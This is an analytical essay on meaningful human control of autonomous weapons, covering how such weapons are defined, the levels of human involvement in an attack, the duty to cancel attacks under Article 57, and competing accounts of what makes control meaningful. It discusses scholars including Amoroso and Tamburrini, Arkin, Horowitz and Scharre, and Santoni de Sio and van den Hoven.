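# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and the operator as fail-safe

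## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still build it, decide where to send it and switch it on. Its sensors then register things like heat, movement, shape or speed, and its software compares the readings with a stored description of a target, called the target profile. If the match is good enough, the weapon strikes. The person who launched it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

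Many states, the Red Cross and campaigners want autonomous weapons to stay under meaningful human control, meaning that human control over their attacks is real rather than nominal. They argue partly that a person should be able to stop a weapon that makes a mistake before it harms civilians. Their other arguments concern criminal responsibility and human dignity. Even those who demand meaningful human control disagree about what it would require.

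### Defining the weapon by what it does

A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets on its own, regardless of how it looks or whether it uses artificial intelligence. Even a crude device that does this counts, while a drone that steers itself through radio jamming does not if a pilot chooses its target.

The US Department of Defense took this approach in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. (The international lawyer Aurel Sari cites the January 2023 version in his study of target selection (Sari 2026).) The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch use nearly the same words. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) see some significance in the fact that the strongest military power, the leading humanitarian organisation and the coordinator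 of the campaign for a ban all describe the same object.

By this definition, autonomous weapons are decades old. Warships have carried radar-guided guns such as the American Phalanx since the 1970s. The crew sets the criteria and switches on the gun, which then finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself, because a human decision on each shot would come too late. Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells, also meet the definition. The South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II meets it in its fully autonomous mode, and a landmine arguably does too, if being set off by a footstep counts as selecting a target.

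The newest weapons in the range are drones that carry a small computer and a camera. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India (2026) cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that human operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked out a specific object, apparently the propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and an examination of the wreckage, which included a commercial Nvidia processor. Russia has not confirmed any of it.

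The Zaporizhzhia case also exposes a weakness in the definition, because the meaning of "select" is unclear. Sari argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selection is a chain of tasks and that humans perform many of them even for a fully autonomous weapon. They choose the category of target, build the profile and decide how closely an object must match it. The machine performs the last task, settling on a particular object. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks on these weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026, saying that attackers who pick out a particular enemy formation have selected their targets themselves, while those who name only a class of targets have left the selection to the weapon. The reported facts don't establish who selected the target in Zaporizhzhia. Arguably the operators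 did if they meant to hit the petrol station and the software only chose the spot, but the drone did if they sent it there to find something worth hitting.

In the doctrine papers that Amoroso and Tamburrini examined, the British Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do this, and nobody can say when one will, so under the British definition the whole debate concerns a distant future. The ministry called everything else "automated", meaning that it follows preset rules and that anyone who knows the rules can foresee what it will do. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that weapons built with machine learning act on sensor readings without following rules that a programmer wrote out. They add that even a rule-following weapon can behave unexpectedly, because its behaviour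 also depends on its surroundings, which are hard to predict in a city at war. A House of Lords committee called the British definition "out of step" with the rest of the world.

The American definition, by contrast, is too broad. It puts a system that shoots down rockets in the same class as a weapon that searches for targets for hours over enemy territory, though only the second has caused much alarm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to isolate the troubling cases by adding a condition: the weapon must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. This matches most people's intuition, but Sparrow offers no measure of complexity, and the Israeli Harpy, one of the weapons that most concern Amoroso and Tamburrini, is fairly simple. They settle for the American wording as a necessary but not sufficient condition for these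 problems to arise. A weapon that meets it may still raise none, depending on what it attacks and where. This seems sensible for a question about control, because a broad definition only identifies the weapons to examine and leaves open how much control each needs.

### Remote control, approval, veto and no intervention

Human involvement in an attack varies a good deal between weapons, and sometimes between settings of the same weapon.

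Under remote control, a person chooses the target and orders the attack. In the ordinary case, the pilot of an armed drone watches a video feed, picks out a target such as a truck, and fires. Automating the flight does not change this. Ukraine's defence ministry has described an interceptor drone that carries out most of its pursuit of an incoming attack drone on its own, but only after an operator has selected the target and ordered it to engage.

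Under approval, the weapon finds a target but attacks only if a human agrees. A sentry gun like the Super aEgis II would work this way if it detected a person crossing a border strip and held its fire until a soldier had looked at the image and consented. The soldier might see that the person is wounded or has their hands up.

With a veto, the weapon attacks unless a human stops it. The standard example is an air-defence battery that fires at incoming shells while an operator watches the screen, ready to break off the attack. US policy allows this arrangement to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for case-by-case decisions, provided the system does not select humans as targets.

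Approval and veto lead to different outcomes when the human does nothing. If the operator is distracted, the radio link fails, or time runs out, the attack goes ahead under a veto but not under approval.

Finally, some weapons operate without human intervention after launch. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles while it looks for a target. Its users can send it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours, by which time what its users knew about the area at launch may be badly out of date.

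Strictly speaking, only the veto and the Harpy's kind of operation fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, since a weapon that waits for approval does not attack without further human intervention. Requiring approval for every attack would therefore mean that the weapon was no longer autonomous. Military writers often speak instead of a human "in the loop" (who has to act before the weapon fires), "on the loop" (who can stop it) or "out of the loop", but states have never agreed on these as legal categories, as Outlook India notes. The same weapon can also fit different categories depending on how it is used. Britain's Brimstone missile can follow a laser that a human points at a chosen target, or it can search a "kill box", an area that the operator has marked out, and hit what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale of five levels, which matters when deciding what kind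 of control each kind of weapon needs.

### The rules an attack has to meet

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. The argument about human control is based mostly on three of its rules.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm that attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. The third rule, precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. They must verify that the target is what they think it is, choose suitable weapons and methods, and, where several targets would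 give a similar advantage, select the one whose attack would endanger civilians least.

An enemy radar shows how the three rules work together. While the radar is guiding missiles, it is a military objective, so an attack on it complies with distinction. If the enemy parks the truck-mounted radar against the wall of a school, it is still a military objective, but under proportionality the attackers have to weigh the children they can expect to kill against what they gain by destroying one radar, and they may have to hold off. As precautions, they would check who is in the building, wait until the truck moves on, or attack another radar in open country.

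In the law of war, expected civilian harm is "excessive" when it is out of proportion to the expected military advantage, whatever its absolute size. An attack that will foreseeably kill civilians can therefore be lawful if the advantage is great enough, but the same expected deaths can make an attack unlawful if it offers little advantage. The test depends on what the attackers could expect beforehand, so the number of dead afterwards does not settle whether the attack was lawful. Police officers work under a stricter test. They may use lethal force only where nothing less will protect life, however important the suspect is as a target. People who disagree about whether a weapon caused "too much" harm are sometimes applying the police standard to a war without noticing.

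Autonomous weapons strain these rules mainly through timing. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is that target. In his example, an army can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but it must still confirm that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van. People can finish all four tasks before launch if a human has picked the target, but if the weapon picks it, the last task has to wait until the weapon is in the air and has found something. The proportionality assessment also has to wait, because nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders against the value of a target without knowing which target it is and what surrounds it.

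Either a human steps back in at that point, the machine does the checking, or people have restricted the weapon so tightly beforehand that little can go wrong. Lawyers disagree about which of these the law permits, but many people have understandably favored the first.

### Where the phrase came from

The British organisation Article 36 put meaningful human control at the centre of the debate. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. From 2013 it circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each attack. The first paper dealt with British policy towards "killer robots".

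The general idea was slightly older. The American directive of 2012 already required weapon designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that US officials preferred "judgment" to "control", which they found misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. An American delegation also argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike may control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment. This is a good point, but it has less force against Article 36, because the word "meaningful" is there to rule out reflexive button-pressing.

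Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons why the phrase "meaningful human control" gained support among governments when calls for an outright ban did not. Anyone can understand it without technical knowledge, so diplomats and engineers could at least discuss the same thing. It is also ambiguous enough that states with very different positions could all endorse it. Finally, states could discuss how much human control any weapon needs, which seemed negotiable, without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins in order to define an autonomous weapon.

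They have done most of that negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons have been on its agenda since 2013, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's members agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding.

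The phrase's ambiguity helped it spread but has also kept it from settling anything. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, even if the weapon operates on its own after launch. At the other extreme, some proposals would permit no autonomy in weapons, which would outlaw rocket-defence systems that hardly anyone objects to. Russia and Austria both supported human control at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted each state to decide what form the control takes and saw no need for new restrictions, while Austria wanted negotiations on a new protocol. By then the Geneva drafts used other wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a discussion of the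 "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" among that month's side events.

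## The fail-safe role and the argument for it

Engineers call a device fail-safe if it goes into a safe state when something breaks. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so the train stops if the pipe bursts, whether or not the driver notices. Weapons can work on the same principle. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), states agreed in 1907 that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them.

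Amoroso and Tamburrini apply the term to a person, the "fail-safe actor" whose task is to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive civilian harm. They want a person in this role because engineered safeguards may not cope with every situation. A burst pipe is easy to detect because the pressure drops. But if a weapon's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, no part has broken and no reading is out of range, so nothing triggers an automatic brake. "Malfunctioning" therefore has to include a weapon that works as built but misidentifies what it detects.

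People fail too, often by not paying attention. If the operator falls asleep, a sentry gun that needs his approval to fire will hold its fire, but one that fires unless he vetoes it will not. An operator with a veto is therefore not fail-safe in the engineering sense, because he can prevent harm only while he is watching. Designers could narrow the difference between the two arrangements by making the weapon stop unless the operator keeps pressing a pedal, as some train drivers must, but an operator who is awake can press a pedal without paying attention.

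However, requiring approval is fail-safe only when the operator fails by not acting. If the operator instead fails by approving every strike without looking, the attack goes ahead. "Safe" here also means safe for the people the weapon might hit. If a battery defending a town from rockets has to wait for a sleeping operator, the delay endangers the people in the town.

The fail-safe role is also narrower than it may sound. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) retells former soldier Paul Scharre's story about a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan, who circled his sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The soldiers did not target her, but a weapon programmed to kill might legally have done so. If she was a lawful target, a weapon that shot her would have worked correctly, and a fail-safe actor would have had nothing to correct. Anyone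 who thinks a person should still have stopped it needs a different argument, probably the one about human dignity.

### The argument and its premises

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue for the role in running prose, but their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomous weapons may break the law in situations where a trained and conscientious soldier would not.
2. Good average performance does not rule out disastrous single errors.
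3. Humans and machines err in different ways, so a human would avoid some of the machine's errors.
4. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.
5. So a human must remain able to step in.

Amoroso and Tamburrini support the first premise with tests in which image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. The testers were looking for inputs that would fool the software, so the results don't show how often such errors would occur in normal use. Mistaking a turtle for a rifle is the more worrying error, because the software identified a weapon where there was none, whereas a bus mistaken for an ostrich would presumably not be attacked. But the premise is only that unlawful errors are a serious possibility, and Amoroso and Tamburrini know of no qualified participant in the debate who denies that.

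The second premise is that a weapon that makes fewer errors than a soldier on average can still make errors a soldier would not. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand and a soldier misidentifies five. The weapon's one mistake may be a school bus in broad daylight that any soldier would have recognised. Replacing the soldier with the weapon then removes five errors but introduces a new one, which a soldier watching the weapon might prevent.

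Whether the operator would catch the machine's errors depends on the third premise, the most important in the argument. AI researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between how machines and humans perceive the world. Software may classify a vehicle from patterns in the image that no person would notice, while a soldier knows what a school bus is for and who is likely to be inside. Humans and machines would therefore plausibly make different mistakes. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples come from image classifiers, not from operators supervising weapons, so they show that machines make strange errors but not that a busy operator would catch them.

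A human and a machine can also err together if they depend on the same information. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who relies on a surveillance feed that has always been accurate, until an enemy secretly takes it over and fills it with false data. The same false data would mislead both an autonomous weapon and an operator who watched it through such a feed.

The fourth premise supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. Attackers are obliged to take only feasible precautions, so they have to keep a human able to intervene only where this is practicable and would spare civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude only that it is questionable whether attackers who eliminate human judgement and supervision can still meet the obligation.

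That leaves open when the human has to be involved. Susanne Burri, a philosopher whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks a conscientious commander can solve the problem beforehand by deploying the weapon only where she can establish that its harm will be permissible. The Dutch similarly hold that control at the planning stage is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that conditions change after launch. If a Harpy has been circling for hours and the enemy drives a radar up to a hospital, the state that launched it still owes the patients a duty of care but has given up the means of fulfilling it.

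### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The fourth premise comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja argue that this duty also matters for weapon functions other than selecting and attacking targets, and for other military systems. Article 57 then lists the precautions in attack, including a duty to warn civilians where circumstances permit. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

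The duty to cancel an attack is the closest thing in the law to a fail-safe actor. If the crew of a video-guided missile see on their screen that the supposed command post is a school, and they can still steer the missile into a field, they must do so.

The text does not settle whether anyone has to monitor a weapon after launching it. The duty arises when a mistake "becomes apparent", and a mistake cannot become apparent to soldiers who are not watching. On a narrow reading, attackers only have to act on the information that reaches them. The problem with this reading is that they could avoid the duty by not monitoring the weapon.

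The ICRC reads the duty more broadly, holding that attackers must collect information up to the launch and, to the extent feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough, because the obligation to cancel continues. Designers of autonomous weapons must therefore let users monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time.

Yet the ICRC makes an exception for weapons that don't allow this. Such a weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched. States required the same kind of fail-safe for sea mines in 1907. These mechanisms dispose of a stray weapon, but they don't stop one that is attacking the wrong target mid-mission.

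"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The ICRC does not accept that an army could use this definition to excuse a lack of human supervision over a weapon that reacts in milliseconds. Attackers who choose a weapon too fast for human intervention must also consider what they could have done with a different one, and the law may require them to use it if that would reduce harm to civilians.

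The ICRC also reports that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Its examples are defensive systems like Phalanx, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could supervise a Harpy over enemy territory. But the report makes it hard to claim that supervision is impracticable in general.

How long the duty lasts depends on when an attack begins, which is also disputed. The ICRC says an attack begins when the weapon is activated. A Harpy NG on a nine-hour search would then be attacking the whole time, and the people who launched it would have to call it off, if they could, if they learned at any point that it was about to hit an unlawful target. If the attack begins only when the weapon has selected its target, the duty to cancel covers little more than the final dive, and before that the attackers would have only the vaguer duty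 of constant care.

Better technology makes the duty more demanding. Devitt observes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people saw it as terrible but not immoral when civilians died because something changed between launch and impact. Unlike an archer, who cannot recall an arrow, an operator with a working radio link may be able to recall a drone. If he can, a death that would once have been bad luck may be his failure to act. Devitt also considers a projectile that aborts its own mission when a child walks into the target building. She finds that preventing the harm seems just, but asks whether such a weapon would still be under meaningful human control.

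Her example raises the question of whether the law requires a human here. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He thinks autonomous weapons may in future do it as well as people or better. He adds that states differ too widely to support the claim that the law already requires human involvement. If he is right, a weapon that detected a child and aborted the attack by itself could satisfy the duty to cancel.

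The ICRC replies that the law binds human beings, who may hand technical tasks to a machine but must themselves judge whether an attack is lawful. It also says that a self-deactivation mechanism alone does not fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC cites a 2023 report in which the Geneva expert group confirmed that control is needed to uphold the rules on precautions. This is weaker evidence against Jensen than it seems, because the cited sentence doesn't mention intervention after launch.

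The ICRC has the better argument on monitoring, because a duty to cancel attacks would have almost no effect if attackers could avoid it by not monitoring them. But even on the ICRC's reading, attackers have to monitor only as far as is feasible. Article 57 therefore supports having a fail-safe actor in many attacks but does not require one in all of them.

### Arkin's objection and the USS Vincennes

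The argument assumes that civilians are better off if a human can intervene. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), regards humans as a large part of the problem and claims that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the identity of a target is uncertain. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. In time it may also have better sensors, combine information from more sources than a person could, and report soldiers who break the rules.

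Arkin supports his low opinion of soldiers with a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, which included needless damage to property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

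These figures bear only indirectly on the fail-safe role. Arkin compares a robot with a soldier, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument depends on comparing a weapon on its own with the same weapon and a human who can stop it. Even a weapon with a better record than any soldier may make errors that a human could catch. An operator whose only power is to stop an attack cannot use it to kick a prisoner or shoot someone in revenge, but he can still do harm by not using it. In the same survey, 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and someone who believes that is unlikely to stop a weapon to protect them.

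Taking the soldier off the battlefield brings some of the advantages Arkin lists, even without autonomy. A drone pilot at a distant base, for example, has no need to shoot first to save his own life. Arkin is not reassured, because he thinks distance numbs people to killing.

The case of the USS Vincennes is harder to dismiss. On 3 July 1988 this American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, which its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data later showed that it had been climbing. Arkin cites the view that the shootdown was partly due to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to distort or neglect information that contradicts what they already believe. He suggests that robots need not be vulnerable to it.

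People, not an autonomous weapon, identified the target and decided to fire on the airliner, so the case shows that a human decision is not a safeguard in itself. The case fits the premise that humans and machines err differently, but here the machine's information was correct and the crew was mistaken. The premise therefore supports having machines check humans as much as having humans check machines. If the ship could have fired only when both the crew and an independent computer classified the aircraft as hostile, either one could have prevented the attack and saved the passengers. Such a rule would also prevent more lawful attacks, including some that the ship needs to survive.

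The Vincennes case is also a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument because scenario fulfilment would affect an operator with a veto. Someone who expects an attack, and whose screen has just shown one, would find it hard to notice signs that it is not real. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would make this worse.

Arkin was cautious about his own project. In 2010 he listed "daunting problems", including the need for software that can reliably tell combatants from non-combatants, and thought it too early to say whether the work would succeed. Three years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation. He expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow, well-defined situations where they would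 work alongside people. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but wrote that if robots ever did better than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini infer from the problems Arkin listed in 2010 that present and foreseeable weapons perform worse than a well-trained soldier in many situations. That inference is becoming weaker, because image recognition has improved a great deal since then. The case for a fail-safe actor is more secure if it rests on the second and third premises, which could still be true of a weapon that outperformed soldiers on average.

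### When an operator improves the outcome

An operator can protect people as a fail-safe only if his errors differ from the weapon's. If both would mistake the same ambulance for a troop carrier, the operator adds nothing except perhaps a delay. Whether their errors differ depends partly on what the operator can see. With a second camera or a report from troops nearby, he might catch an error that he would miss if he saw only the weapon's picture with a box drawn around the supposed target.

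To be useful as a fail-safe, the operator must also be more likely to stop a wrong attack than a right one. Making different errors from the weapon is not enough, since someone who decided by tossing a coin would do that too, and would stop half of the weapon's lawful attacks along with half of its mistakes. The premises do not guarantee that the operator meets this requirement, because a human can see the world differently from a machine and still judge the doubtful cases worse.

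The operator's interventions should also be right more often than wrong. A false abort, in which the operator stops a lawful and correct attack, can lead to deaths. An incoming shell may kill the soldiers the weapon was defending, or a rocket launcher may escape and fire on a town the next day. If the weapon rarely errs, even a careful operator may stop more correct attacks than mistaken ones, because there are so many more correct ones to misjudge.

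"More often right than wrong" is only a rule of thumb, because one mistake can do more harm than the other. If a weapon is about to strike a parked radar that it could strike equally well an hour later, a needless stop does little harm, and the operator should intervene on suspicion alone. If he is defending a ship against what may be an incoming missile, a needless stop could kill everyone on board. The captain of the Vincennes believed his ship was in this kind of danger.

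## What makes human control meaningful

An operator can take part in every attack a weapon makes without controlling any of them. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. He could prevent any shot by not pressing the button, but he knows nothing about the targets, so he can't tell which shots to prevent.

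Hardly anyone would call this meaningful control, but people disagree about what the man in the room is missing, especially about whether he would need to be able to stop the weapon after it has fired.

### Three lists of conditions

The strictest of the well-known lists is in *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014). The committee (ICRAC) is a group of experts who want to restrict military robots, and is unconnected with the Red Cross's ICRC. Its statement sets three minimum conditions. The weapon's commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and must notice and react to any changes since the attack was planned. They must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm. They must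 also have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

An operator who met these conditions would make a good fail-safe actor. If a bus pulled up beside the truck he was attacking, he would see it, have time to think, and be able to call off the strike.

However, ICRAC's conditions fit badly with its own view of defensive weapons. In the same statement, ICRAC says that guns like Phalanx may be acceptable because they work in uncluttered surroundings and people monitor them constantly and can shut them down fast. But nobody has time to deliberate about a missile that is seconds away from the ship. Either it is enough for the crew to deliberate before they switch the gun on, or some weapons are acceptable without meaningful control.

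Horowitz and Scharre object that ICRAC describes a kind of control that has rarely or never existed in war. Commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and even a rock cannot be called back once thrown. They argue that because ICRAC's definition would rule out even the sling, it cannot identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

The catapult is a good argument against requiring "full" awareness. ICRAC's later *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* asks for full awareness only when the operator initiates an attack, although the operator must still be able to notice later changes and abort. The catapult is a weaker argument against requiring the ability to abort, because its rock flies for a few seconds towards something the thrower chose, whereas a loitering weapon may select its own target hours after launch. SIPRI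 (2020) describes the worry about autonomy as a growing distance, in time, space and understanding, between a human decision to use force and its consequences. The ability to call the weapon back matters more as that distance grows.

Horowitz and Scharre built their own list by looking at how people control weapons that cause little controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that fire by themselves under human supervision. Horowitz and Scharre consider the humans in control in these cases and derive three components from them:

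- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a target that others selected may rely on their work, in which case they are responsible for the selection and the pilot is responsible for dropping the bomb.

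Nothing on this list requires anyone to be able to stop an attack. Horowitz and Scharre consider a missile to be under control even if nobody can recall it, provided its operators understand how it will behave. They say that a requirement to abort weapons after launch "lack[s] feasibility and precedent". This is reasonable for a missile that flies for a minute towards a target somebody chose, but as a rule for all weapons it would make the fail-safe actor optional. Deriving a standard from accepted practice is also risky, because nobody can then use the standard to criticise that practice.

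In Article 36's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the researcher Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes name four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action and a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They say that these elements increase control, but not how much of each is enough.

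Timely action partly means that a person must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Someone who launches a Harpy based on last week's reports about where civilians are sheltering does not meet this requirement, even if he can call the weapon back.

Roff and Moyes are less clear about who should intervene. For weapons that are faster than people, they ask for some feature that allows intervention by "another system, process, or human", and they say that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Yet they also write that the key is to ensure that one or more people can act and intervene. A gun whose only safeguard is a circuit that shuts it down automatically seems to meet the first requirement but not the second.

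The lists differ partly in what people should control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the phrase may refer to weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. Design and testing give people control over a weapon system, while ICRAC's conditions concern each attack. Even "individual attack" is ambiguous. If a missile searches a kill box that contains six trucks, it is unclear whether its operator must control one attack or six possible ones.

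Strict conditions have led critics to suspect that requiring meaningful human control amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre report that many supporters of a ban favour the requirement because they think autonomous weapons are unlikely to meet it. ICRAC's conditions come close to a ban because they require a human to deliberate about every target, which in effect means approving every attack.

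Article 36 (2016) replies that it has always presented the phrase as an approach for structuring debate. That is a fair defence of Roff and Moyes, who leave the decision about where to draw the line to political negotiation, but a poor one of ICRAC's minimum conditions. Even where the suspicion is correct, it isn't an argument against strict conditions. If there are good reasons for the conditions, armies should not use weapons that do not meet them, whatever the rule is called. The objection works better as a complaint about candour, because a government that endorses "human control" should know whether it is agreeing to give up Iron Dome.

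### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise an excellent reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to act on it, so the process behind her behaviour does not respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed man's behaviour may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people behind it as one such process and adapt the two requirements into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

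A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander does not want to strike a building with children inside. The weapon's way of detecting children then has to satisfy two conditionals, which the philosopher Robert Nozick used in a similar form to define knowledge:

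- If there were children in the building, the system would register them.
- If there were no children in the building, the system would not register any.

The system also has to change its behaviour in response. It need not be infallible, but it must be reliable enough for its purpose, including in situations it could have encountered but did not.

Their example of a failure is an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and classified new pictures correctly. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had been taken in winter landscapes, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise pass its trials by recognising the sand behind the enemy's tanks, and then attack a tractor in a desert.

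Designers can improve tracking by simplifying a system's surroundings as well as by improving the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could remain under meaningful control on a road built to keep them out. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise civilians might meet the tracking condition in a stretch of sea without any.

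The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a driver who is too drunk to control his car when he crashes, but whose responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink.

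The tracing condition can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. No individual has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody satisfies the condition.

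Neither condition requires a human to watch the attack. The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control without an operator involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that procedures are enough. A general would have to judge, for example, whether the weapon can obey the law in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could hack it. She may be unable to make these judgements even if a regulation requires them. They also thought that the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons well enough to attack without supervision in unstructured surroundings.

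### Whose reasons count

Tracking requires a weapon to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator, and they accept that people with different values will disagree about which reasons are relevant.

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds another ambiguity, between motivating and normative reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy headquarters and believes a certain building is one. Her desire and belief are her motivating reason for attacking it. If the building is really a school, that fact counts against the attack whether or not she knows it, which makes it a normative reason. A weapon would hit the school if it tracked her motivating reasons, but not if it tracked the normative ones.

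Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires normative reasons, because the theory behind the tracking condition treats control as an ability to act for good reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to her good reasons to stop.

His reading changes the result in one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. On his reading, the weapon fails the condition because only good reasons count.

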